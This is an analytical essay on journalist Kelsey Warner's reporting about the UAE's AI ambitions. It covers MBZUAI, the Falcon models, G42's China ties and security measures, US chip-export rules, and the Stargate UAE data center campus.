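# Kelsey Warner's reporting on Gulf AI ambitions and investment

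## Kelsey Warner's career and her early reporting on UAE AI policy

Kelsey Warner is a journalist in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who covers business and technology for Semafor Gulf, the regional edition of an American news company. AI is only part of her beat, but she has written about the UAE's AI plans since 2019, when they were little more than a strategy document and a new university. She later covered the country's data centers, American chips and investments in companies such as OpenAI. Her articles are a usable record of how a small oil state tried to buy and build its way into the AI industry, and of what its officials said as it did so.

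According to her biography at The Circuit, a business news outlet where she was UAE editor, Warner studied at the University of Massachusetts Boston, took a master's degree at Columbia's journalism school, and worked for a Boston nonprofit that gave emergency money to families facing homelessness. At Forbes Middle East she covered the region's first unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) and the billionaire families who run its conglomerates. She then joined The National, an English-language daily in Abu Dhabi, where she was founding editor of the Future section, wrote a weekly newsletter on frontier technology and co-hosted the business podcast. She joined Semafor with the launch of its Gulf edition on 16 September 2024. *Semafor Gulf launches today with inaugural editorial team* (Pattni, 2024) listed her as one of two reporters under the editor, Mohammed Sergie. In the edition's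 first newsletter, Smith (2024) credited her and the technology editor, Reed Albergotti, with breaking news of the chipmaker Nvidia's deal with the Emirati company G42.

Warner covers a wide beat at Semafor. In June 2026, her author page listed stories on AI investment, a new aircraft hangar for Emirates and a Dubai longevity agency.

### The institutions in her reporting

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs two of the companies Warner covers most, G42 and MGX. G42 is Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI group. Fortune (2024) described it as a company he controls, and Microsoft bought a stake in it for $1.5 billion in 2024. MGX is an AI investment company that G42 and Mubadala launched that year, and it now holds stakes in several American AI developers. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, belonging to the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

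The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon language models. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, it is the applied research arm of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, so the government of Abu Dhabi controls it too. HUMAIN, the Saudi counterpart to G42, is a state-backed AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Warner's colleague Matthew Martin writes much of Semafor's Saudi AI coverage.

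All of these institutions depend on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The most advanced chips are American designs, and Gulf buyers can get them only if the US government licenses their export. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models), are also American. In May 2025 the two countries announced the UAE–US AI campus, a planned 5-gigawatt group of data centers. A week later, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) announced the first gigawatt of the campus, which G42 is building for OpenAI.

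### A university first

Warner began her reporting years before MGX, HUMAIN and the campus existed. In 2017, the UAE published a strategy for using AI in government and transforming eight sectors, including space, water and education. That year it also appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI. In October 2019, Warner covered the launch of a new university in *World's first artificial intelligence university to open in Abu Dhabi*, a news report that included interviews with outside analysts. She called the university the country's biggest effort yet to train a workforce for AI.

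The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is named after the then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, now the UAE's president. It began as a graduate school, with master's and doctoral programmes in machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. More than a hundred graduate programmes elsewhere already taught AI, mainly in North America, China and Britain, so the university set out to compete by offering every student a full scholarship, a monthly stipend, health insurance and housing. The founding trustees included Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Beijing investor Kai-Fu Lee and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. In 2019 an Abu Dhabi institution could still draw on both American and Chinese expertise, and no one in the article remarked on it.

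The piece cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with a gain for the UAE of about 14 per cent of its output. Yet the data firm Magnitt found only 128 start-ups using AI in the whole of the Middle East and North Africa, and together they had raised $18 million. Half of that had arrived in 2019, which Magnitt's analyst thought might be the start of a trend. Faisal Hamady, a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, told Warner that more than 20 countries had national AI strategies and that it was "a bit of a positioning game". She did not press the point, but his remark fits the start-up numbers better than the comparison of AI with electricity and the railroad made by Sultan Al Jaber, the minister who chaired the university's board.

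Her article also presents the "world's first" label as fact. Two days later, Times Higher Education's *UAE claims world first with AI-focused university* (2019) attributed the label to the UAE. Neither article mentions rules for AI. UAE policy at this stage was about talent and economic diversification.

### Three weeks in 2023

Regulation entered her coverage in the spring of 2023, some months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 19 May Al Olama spoke at the Connectivity Forum, a conference that the newspaper itself ran, and the story that followed in The National (2023) appears under Warner's name in the paper's list of her articles. He called for a global coalition to regulate how countries develop and use AI, on the model of nuclear monitoring. If a state enriches uranium to weapons grade, he said, the world finds out whether or not the state discloses it, and there should be "the same level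 of oversight on AI". His reason was that harm crosses borders. The UAE could have the best safeguards on Earth and still suffer if a system went wrong in China, the United States or Britain. Nor, in his view, could governments wait for company chiefs to settle a plan with American lawmakers. (The article names one of these chiefs as "Microsoft chief executive Sundar Pichai"; Pichai runs Google.)

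Six days later, TII, an Abu Dhabi government institute, released its language model Falcon 40B as open source. In *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, Warner (2023) combined the official announcement with an interview with Ebtesam Almazrouei, a director at TII's AI laboratory. Falcon 40B has 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. TII released these parameters, also called weights, for others to use. It also invited proposals for applications and promised the best ones free computing power through its parent body's commercial arm.

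Warner wrote that such decisions were dividing the industry. Google and OpenAI kept their leading models closed and said that others could use them to produce misinformation or other dangerous content. Supporters of open release replied that closed systems unfairly hold back innovation, and Almazrouei added that openness makes a model more transparent and its makers more accountable. Warner also quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had told The New York Times that the winning platform "will be the open one". Compromise is difficult because a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Al Olama's uranium comparison fits this situation poorly, since inspectors can watch an enrichment plant but not every computer that holds a downloaded file. Arguably, though, a model of Falcon's size in 2023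 was far too weak to pose a comparable danger. Warner does not connect the two events in her article, and she quotes three people in favour of openness and nobody against it.

Two details in Warner's article need correcting or at least qualifying. The article describes a decision to "freely give away" the technology, but TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) shows that the institute dropped its royalties on commercial use only on 31 May. For the first six days, the model was open to inspect and modify, but businesses still faced a charge. One of the article's quotations from Almazrouei, about Abu Dhabi's "commitment to fostering collaboration across sectors", also appears almost word for word in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement. Organisations often supply quotes this way, but it means that part of what reads like an interview was prepared text.

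On 6 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions for an hour at Hub71, a government-backed start-up centre in Abu Dhabi. Warner (2023) reported the session in *Sam Altman*. Altman flattered his hosts, saying that the UAE had talked about AI "since before it was cool" and that he hoped the region would be central to a global conversation about safety. He retreated from an earlier suggestion that ChatGPT might leave Europe over the EU's draft rules, saying that OpenAI had made no threat and that "regulation in Europe is good". He also backed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Warner linked this to Al Olama's proposal from the previous month.

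A week earlier Altman had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Abu Dhabi, Warner wrote, he "tempered those views". He said AI systems were "tools and not creatures", and people could stay involved at every stage of the technology's development if they chose to. The two positions are closer than her wording implies, because someone can see AI as a tool and still think that careless use of it could be catastrophic. The emphasis had changed, and perhaps the audience had too. In February 2024, Altman proposed the UAE as a place to test AI under controlled conditions and learn which rules made sense. Fortune noted that he was by then courting Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture. MBZUAI later gave him its first honorary doctorate, according to Gulf News' *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

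Warner has not published a view on AI risk or alignment, as far as her articles and author pages show. She comes closest in a background sentence about experts raising the alarm, which appears in almost identical form in the Al Olama and Altman stories.

### What the officials say now

Al Olama's tone had already shifted by the end of 2023. That November he told Al-Monitor (2023) that regulating everything with the word AI in it was "a non-starter". The same month, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that he had compared the risk of overregulation to the calligraphers who, he said, kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years. A year later, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024) reported that he was again warning that governments had to set boundaries or risk losing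 control.

Al Olama has more power over AI policy in 2026 than he had when Warner first quoted him. In June the UAE set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which he heads and which reports to the cabinet. Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* lists drafting AI legislation and increasing the sector's contribution to the economy among the authority's duties, so the same body promotes the industry and writes its rules. The National (2026) reported that at the United Nations in Geneva the next month, he urged cautious optimism and said that AI must be open to the many to avoid becoming tyrannical.

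His fullest recent statement is an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, which the Dubai daily Al Bayan summarised on 8 October in *عمر العلماء* (2026). He said the UAE will not slow AI down and does not ask companies to halt. He thought that people greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do, and he ruled out the bleakest scenarios while granting that risks exist. He argued that companies that call themselves "labs" sound like public-spirited institutions when they are businesses seeking revenue, so the debate should turn from whether the technology is dangerous to how governments hold these firms responsible. He also said that the UAE already has anticipatory rules that do not restrict innovation and that no other country applies such rules, though Al Bayan's summary does not name any of the rules.

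Faisal Al Bannai, who praised the Falcon release in Warner's article as head of TII's parent council and now advises the UAE's president, is blunter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development on safety grounds, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. At an AI fair in Abu Dhabi on 6 October, Al Bannai dismissed such talk as "blah, blah" because everyone was going ahead at full speed, according to Peljto (2026), in *Al Banai na sajmu AI u Abu Dabiju*, a report for the Serbian daily Danas. Altman and the Emiratis had publicly agreed about oversight in 2023, but three years later the Emiratis opposed the slowdown he supported. The UAE also has money at stake, since MGX is an investor in Anthropic.

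Al Olama's position seems narrower than his 2023 proposal, which covered the development and use of AI in general, though he can fairly say that he asked then only for monitoring, never for a halt. He still wants international agreement on some things. Christou (2026) reported in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* that he called on the major powers on 14 October to reach a consensus about AI in weapons. But nuclear monitoring is useful because it backs up limits that states have accepted. Oversight by a government that has ruled out slowing AI down is weaker. It is closer to making companies pay for damage afterwards, which does little about damage too large for any company to pay for.

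The UAE's economic ambition has grown since the university opened, but its aim has hardly changed. Abigael (2026) reports in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* that G42's Peng Xiao told a Dubai conference on 26 October that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy. Al Olama warned the same audience of disruption in the public and private sectors. After wartime strikes on Gulf data centers began in February 2026, Al Olama said that the UAE would change its requirements for data centers and stop publicising their locations, as Stan (2026) reported in *UAE minister*.

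### Owners, sponsors and the law

The National belongs to International Media Investments, an Abu Dhabi company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and a brother of both the president and Sheikh Tahnoon. Warner's early articles on state AI projects therefore appeared in a paper owned by one of the state's most senior officials. The National says it is regulated by IPSO, the British press standards body, to which readers can complain about accuracy.

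UAE law limits what any reporter in the country can publish. The 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime (Federal Decree-Law No. 34) makes it an offence to spread false news online, including news that contradicts official announcements, or to publish material that damages the state's reputation. Courts can impose prison terms. The 2023 media law (Federal Decree-Law No. 55) requires respect for the system of government and its institutions. A reporter in Abu Dhabi who uses an unnamed source for a story about a state company therefore takes a personal risk that a colleague in New York does not. There is no evidence that either law changed any specific article by Warner.

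Semafor Gulf has American owners and a free newsletter, so its income has to come from sources other than readers. At the launch, Pattni named four partners for digital and event collaborations: First Abu Dhabi Bank, G42, Mubadala and Invest Qatar. Warner covers two of them. Smith's launch edition of the newsletter opened with an item on G42 that called American approval of the company's chip purchase "a major coup". In March 2026, Sergie (2026) wrote in *Semafor Gulf and a golden age under fire* that the publication had nearly 40,000 readers and that the company was hiring to bring its gatherings of decision-makers to the region. Semafor as a whole had raised $30 million from investors that January.

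Warner also gets stories from the events. Her article on AIQ, an energy AI company that came out of G42 and the state oil company ADNOC, includes a photograph of AIQ's chief executive on stage at Semafor Gulf Live. But her Semafor author page also lists stories that a sponsor would not have commissioned, including a report that executives see bottlenecks in the UAE's AI development beyond chip supply and another on Altman calling off a trip to Abu Dhabi.

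## Chip exports and whether G42 can be trusted

American officials restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to the Gulf mainly because they feared that China would end up using them. Export controls on China are much stricter, but a Chinese company could get around them if someone shipped it chips from a data center in Abu Dhabi, or if the data center's owner rented out the chips' processing power over the internet.

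The officials had particular reason to worry about G42. Fortune (2023) reported that Huawei, a Chinese technology company on an American trade blacklist, had supplied G42 with servers and other data center equipment. According to reports cited in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in August 2026, American officials had learned from intercepted communications that China hoped to use G42 to steal technology and AI algorithms.

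In late November 2023, The New York Times described American efforts to separate G42 from China. Within two weeks, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei. G42 denied the newspaper's allegations and said that since 2022 its strategy had been not to engage with Chinese companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with a Huawei phase-out announced at the end of 2023. Xiao later told Bloomberg that G42 had divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*.

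"Divested" may overstate what G42 did. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a report hostile to the chip exports, cites a July 2024 Bloomberg story reporting that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took on G42's China fund. The Democrats treat this as an attempt to hide the connection. G42 did give up the holdings, but to a firm that is also based in Abu Dhabi.

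Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. The deal also let Microsoft audit how G42 used the technology, so one of G42's inspectors had a financial stake in its success.

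### The scoop of September 2024

Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) revealed that the US had approved the sale of Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year, and that G42 was starting to install them. The order included a "sizable" number of H100s, then the usual chip for training large models. Semafor published the scoop on 13 September 2024, three days before its Gulf edition launched, and the edition's first newsletter credited it to Reed Albergotti and Warner.

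Semafor's report of the approval relies on one person "with knowledge of the matter". It cites unnamed "people familiar with the matter" on the hardware and physical security of the data centers, but gives no source for most of the other security measures. G42 and Nvidia declined to comment. Semafor did not name any American officials or give the number of chips or the license terms. Much of the detail about cameras and cooling systems probably came from G42's side, since few other people would know it, and it flatters the company. The detail may be accurate, but no outsider had checked it in print.

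Each measure answers a particular threat. G42 built its new data centers only with hardware from Western countries, the sources said, so that no Chinese supplier could leave a backdoor, a hidden way into the system. It also stripped older sites of every part with Chinese ties, even parts that nobody was using. ("Western" must be a loose term here, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best chips.)

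The servers are physically separate from the building's other systems, such as cooling and security cameras. These systems are often easy to hack, and an intruder can sometimes use them to reach servers on the same network. Encryption protects the data if someone does reach the servers. Semafor called the encryption "military-level" and cited FIPS 140-2, a general US government standard with four levels of strictness, but didn't say which level applied.

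G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and it bars Chinese nationals from working in the data centers. Screening workers keeps out insiders who might copy data or plug in a device, and screening customers should catch a company that is renting on someone else's behalf. G42 also hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defenses and find weaknesses, known as red teaming.

The most unusual measure is G42's constant monitoring of its machines, which shows changes in how much compute each customer uses. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions rises and falls through the day. An operator can often tell the two apart without reading the customer's data, so G42 might notice someone building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. But it would not learn what the model was for, and a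 careful customer could split the work among several providers to avoid detection.

Most of these measures guard against people who try to get past G42, but they do much less if G42, or someone in the government above it, decides to give a customer access. The company chooses the customers, pays the testers and reads the monitoring data, and Semafor did not describe any right for American officials to see the results.

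### What encryption does for data sovereignty

G42's security work began with a worry about the United States. The 2018 CLOUD Act can oblige American cloud companies to hand over a customer's data in a criminal investigation even when the data is stored abroad, and China has laws with a similar reach. Emirati officials saw the CLOUD Act as a loss of data sovereignty, a country's control over who can read its data. The UAE was building a DNA database of its citizens for medical research and did not want a foreign court to have access to it.

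Building a rival to Azure or Amazon's cloud would have cost too much, so G42 wrote software that runs on top of Azure. It uses Microsoft's Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it. If an Emirati health agency stored genetic records this way and an American court ordered Microsoft to produce them, Microsoft would have to comply, but it could hand over only encrypted files that investigators would need a key to read. This protection works only if Microsoft doesn't hold the keys, and Semafor did not report who does. G42 now sells the product to other customers, including governments.

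The encryption controls who can read the data, but not who may use the chips. A Chinese developer could set up a company in a third country, pass G42's screening, rent several thousand chips and train a model on its own data, without stealing anything or taking a chip out of Abu Dhabi. The encryption would protect this customer too, since Microsoft could not look inside the job to see what it was. Only G42's screening and compute monitoring could prevent this. G42 was offering clients a product that shields them from American courts while promising Washington oversight of those clients, which the same product makes harder.

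### Albergotti's opinion and the article's counterargument

Semafor separates reporting from opinion, and the opinion in this article, under the heading "Reed's view", is Albergotti's, not Warner's. He argued that American and Emirati interests were fairly well aligned. He wrote that China might break into any data center, and that American ones could even be the greater risk, given how hard G42 had worked to win over US officials. He also thought that G42 would bring American technology to poorer countries where Chinese companies might otherwise establish themselves. Microsoft would make little money there at first, but the UAE could treat these markets as a long-term bet in the national interest.

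The second argument is better. The first compares the two places only on break-ins, which G42 may well prevent better than many American operators, and leaves out the owner's choices.

Under "Room for Disagreement", the article gives the counterargument that the UAE remains close to China. China was its largest non-oil trading partner, with $81 billion of trade in 2023, and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, was in Abu Dhabi that same week. The objection is fairly weak, because a country can import Chinese steel and sneakers without passing Nvidia chips to China. The article would have been stronger with a critic who asked about rented compute.

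### From licenses to a list of approved buyers

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that the UAE could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. A preliminary agreement with the UAE then provided for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. But older rules still required a license for every sale, and the licenses came slowly.

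On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to HUMAIN, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). That was about a third of the yearly share G42 had hoped for. HUMAIN had talked of 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that 35,000 chips are enough for one 100-megawatt data center, and that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026. Semafor had reported H100s arriving in 2024, so the "first batch" probably refers only to the newer chips.

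In February 2026 G42 offered more monitoring, with plans to build location checks and cryptographic tracking of American chips into its data centers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. This would create a "common operating picture", a shared view of how G42 uses the chips. It would address the main weakness of the 2024 safeguards because Americans would also see the monitoring data. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a House committee that G42 had agreed to build the system and that it could give American policymakers "total transparency". But Helberg also called the scheme voluntary. By April the State Department was saying only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the shared view, though it praised a separate compliance system that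 G42 already operated, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

The biggest change came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its rules for the UAE. The text, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the license requirement for the country as a whole and exempts a list of buyers:

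- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for AI chips and servers only
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. BIS also promised to look favourably on license applications that involve MGX. HUMAIN gained nothing, since the rule covers only the UAE.

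G42's exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again to keep their status. (*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April, but the published text has 6 April in two places.) The rule does not define a US company. If the companies miss the deadline, the commerce secretary can still approve a new application after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide.

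### The case for the exports and the case against

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its own system of export controls. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that American technology companies also stand to earn more. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the rule would strengthen AI security and called some commentary on it inaccurate, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

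The critics' most serious argument concerns rented compute. Just Security argued that the limits on remote Chinese access to data centers in the UAE were conditions of the export licenses. A buyer that no longer needs a license doesn't have to accept those conditions. Supporters can point out that the rule requires both the final recipient and every end user of a chip to be on the approved list, and that separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users still apply. But export law generally treats an end user as someone who receives the goods, and a company renting computing time over the internet arguably doesn't. The July rule also has no clause about remote customers. The critics seem to me mostly right on this point, though Just Security's phrase "near-unfettered access" goes too far for an exemption with an expiry date.

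The two sides also disagree about whether G42 has cut its ties with China. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, it had. Senate Banking Democrats point to the Lunate transfer and make a more serious charge, that American intelligence caught G42 providing US technology that improved Chinese missiles. Their source for the missile charge is an October 2025 Financial Times article, but its headline refers to "UAE technology". The difference matters because passing on American technology could break US export law. The intelligence dates from the Biden years, and the Democrats do not say whether the alleged transfer came before or after G42's break with China, so the charge is stronger evidence about G42's past than about its current conduct.

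An investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, has made the argument more bitter. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of the business for half a billion dollars. Xiao joined its board. House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate whether this had influenced the approval of 500,000 chips, a figure from the preliminary agreement; the license that followed was for far fewer. Helberg rejected the suggestion and said that the administration wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW noted that there had been no finding of improper conduct. The timing gives good grounds for an investigation, but it does not show that the chips are unsafe in Abu Dhabi, and the critics sometimes treat the two questions as one.

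Even sound export rules need people to enforce them. The August 2026 Senate letter cites a Politico report that staff warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead, and the head of BIS has said enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

The Senate Democrats cite Warner's article of 20 October 2025 on Cerebras's plans to expand in the UAE. G42 had trained its models with Cerebras, an American chipmaker, in California and Texas, and was an investor in the company and its largest customer. Two months after the article, Semafor (2025) reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor and that, according to Reuters, the connection had delayed Cerebras's stock market listing.

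### An American G42

G42 has until April to change its ownership or win a fresh approval. Days after the July rule, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was thinking of selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that a new company in the United States was another option. G42 would not comment, and no one had made a final decision. G42 already has American shareholders in Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but selling a majority stake would give American companies control.

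TNW overstated the security American ownership would bring when it argued that ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing. The American companies on the July list are also there by regulation, and a later administration could remove them. An American majority owner would still improve on voluntary monitoring, because US courts and regulators could hold it responsible. Nobody has published the terms that would determine whether American ownership would change who decides on customers in Abu Dhabi, including whether Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, would remain chairman.

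Politics in Washington could also shift before April. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported that lawmakers have used the turmoil at Nvidia to push for chip-control bills in the annual defense act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, announce fewer new ones and pay more attention to who uses the chips. On 15 November the UAE and Qatar joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

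## Building data centers and an AI industry in the Gulf

G42 wants American chips mainly for the UAE–US AI campus. The two governments planned 5 gigawatts of data centers there, spread over 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi and powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Semafor's *UAE pledges to ‘fast-track’ US AI plans* (2025) gave 2030 as the target for full capacity.

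The Commerce Department said that American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud services) and other approved cloud providers would be able to use the computing power. From Abu Dhabi they could reach nearly half of the world's population, everyone within 2,000 miles, with little delay. The shorter delay is a modest advantage, because a signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 2,000 miles and back through optical fibre, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer. A user in India would hardly notice if the servers were in Virginia. The UAE's energy, land and state money are better reasons to build there, as are local customers who must keep their data in the country.

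### Stargate UAE so far

G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, through its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the networking equipment, and SoftBank is a backer, according to Converge Digest. News reports sometimes confuse Stargate UAE with the whole campus; The National, for example, wrote in April 2026 of a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE data centre". In October 2025, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* reported that G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the wider campus.

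The opening date for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts has slipped slightly. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, as Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. He also said that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips and compared going to 35,000 to accelerating from 5 to 250 kilometres an hour. That is a fiftyfold increase, but his chip numbers imply about seventeenfold. By June 2026 the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 26 October G42 still expected to open the first phase in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

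The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers, put the running capacity at zero in its 18 November update of *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and projected 200 megawatts for December. Epoch inferred the zero from the building schedule, because its newest satellite image was a year old. The estimate is still plausible, since G42 would probably have announced an opening.

Epoch expects the full gigawatt in January 2028. That is earlier than G42's own estimate, made in October 2025, of about three more years. G42's date looks safer, because Epoch assumes that work on further buildings began soon after its last image and does not mention the Iran war in its explanation.

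### What Warner's sources say is scarce

In May 2026 Warner reported for Semafor that chips were not the only bottleneck in the UAE's AI plans. Her main source, Paul Bloch, co-founder of the Californian data storage company DDN, said projects were waiting for chips, suitable data centers, power and people who know how to deploy the equipment: "It's all of it at once." Warner disclosed that DDN sells to G42 and works with Nvidia and Aleria, a unit of Sheikh Tahnoon's International Holding Company. Bloch therefore knows the market well but also has a commercial interest in it.

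He seems to be right about buildings. Epoch notes that a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late. In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the region's planned data centers as almost entirely at the design stage.

The evidence on power is more mixed, since MEED also counts power among the things the Gulf has. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full capacity could use electricity equal to a quarter of current UAE demand. But the first 200 megawatts are a twenty-fifth of the campus, or about 1 per cent of national demand, and the UAE can surely supply that much. Power would then become a serious constraint only as the campus grows. Bloch may also have meant grid connections, which can delay a single site for years even when the country has spare generating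 capacity.

An unnamed G42 executive told Warner that the Iran conflict was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE. Her Semafor author page lists two stories from the following weeks that give mixed evidence. One, based on a lively annual gathering at Hub71, is about start-up founders who were still coming to Abu Dhabi despite the war. The other is about a survey of 546 firms in which UAE employers planned to cut staff. Neither is much evidence about data center engineers. A founder who comes for an event is making a different decision from an engineer who moves a family to a country under missile attack, and the G42 executive was in a better position to know about the engineers.

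Bloch's cost estimate is harder to accept. He said that a large data center build that cost $100 million five months earlier "probably costs $200 to $250 million today". Warner attributes the increase to global competition for resources and gives no second source for the numbers. The period, from December 2025 to May 2026, also includes the start of the war, but Bloch did not separate the two causes.

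Published figures for Stargate UAE don't show costs more than doubling since December. Reuters put the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion in September 2026, and Epoch's projection in November was $37.9 billion. Epoch's figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt for both the first 200 megawatts and the whole cluster. If costs had more than doubled, these estimates should be tens of billions of dollars apart, or much higher. This is a weak test because Reuters may have repeated an old figure and Epoch models costs without seeing invoices.

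Bloch could still be right about his own part of the market, because memory and storage prices can rise much faster than those of concrete or cooling. He also has an interest in saying so, since customers who expect prices to keep rising will order sooner. His estimate is one supplier's impression, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole campus.

### The war and the redesign

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location.

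These details come from a Reuters report of 11 September, which ran in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters spoke to six anonymous sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Two confirmed the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. Four said the UAE would now probably spread the project over a network of data centers across the country instead of building it all on one campus.

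Officials were also considering these protections, according to Reuters' sources:

- building some data centers underground, and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains
- interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming equipment
- blast-resistant concrete, with additional backup power and cooling

Two of the sources said the first phase would go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. The dispersal therefore mainly concerns capacity G42 has yet to build. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review", which is consistent with what the sources said. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timelines.

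Three days later, Warner (2026) covered the redesign in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, a short item that summarised and credited the Reuters report. She also cited a Financial Times interview with the head of Dubai Airports, who is considering underground construction at the city's relocated airport. The comparison is useful because it shows that the AI campus is not a special case. Her headline is too firm, however, because she reports only that the UAE is considering the move.

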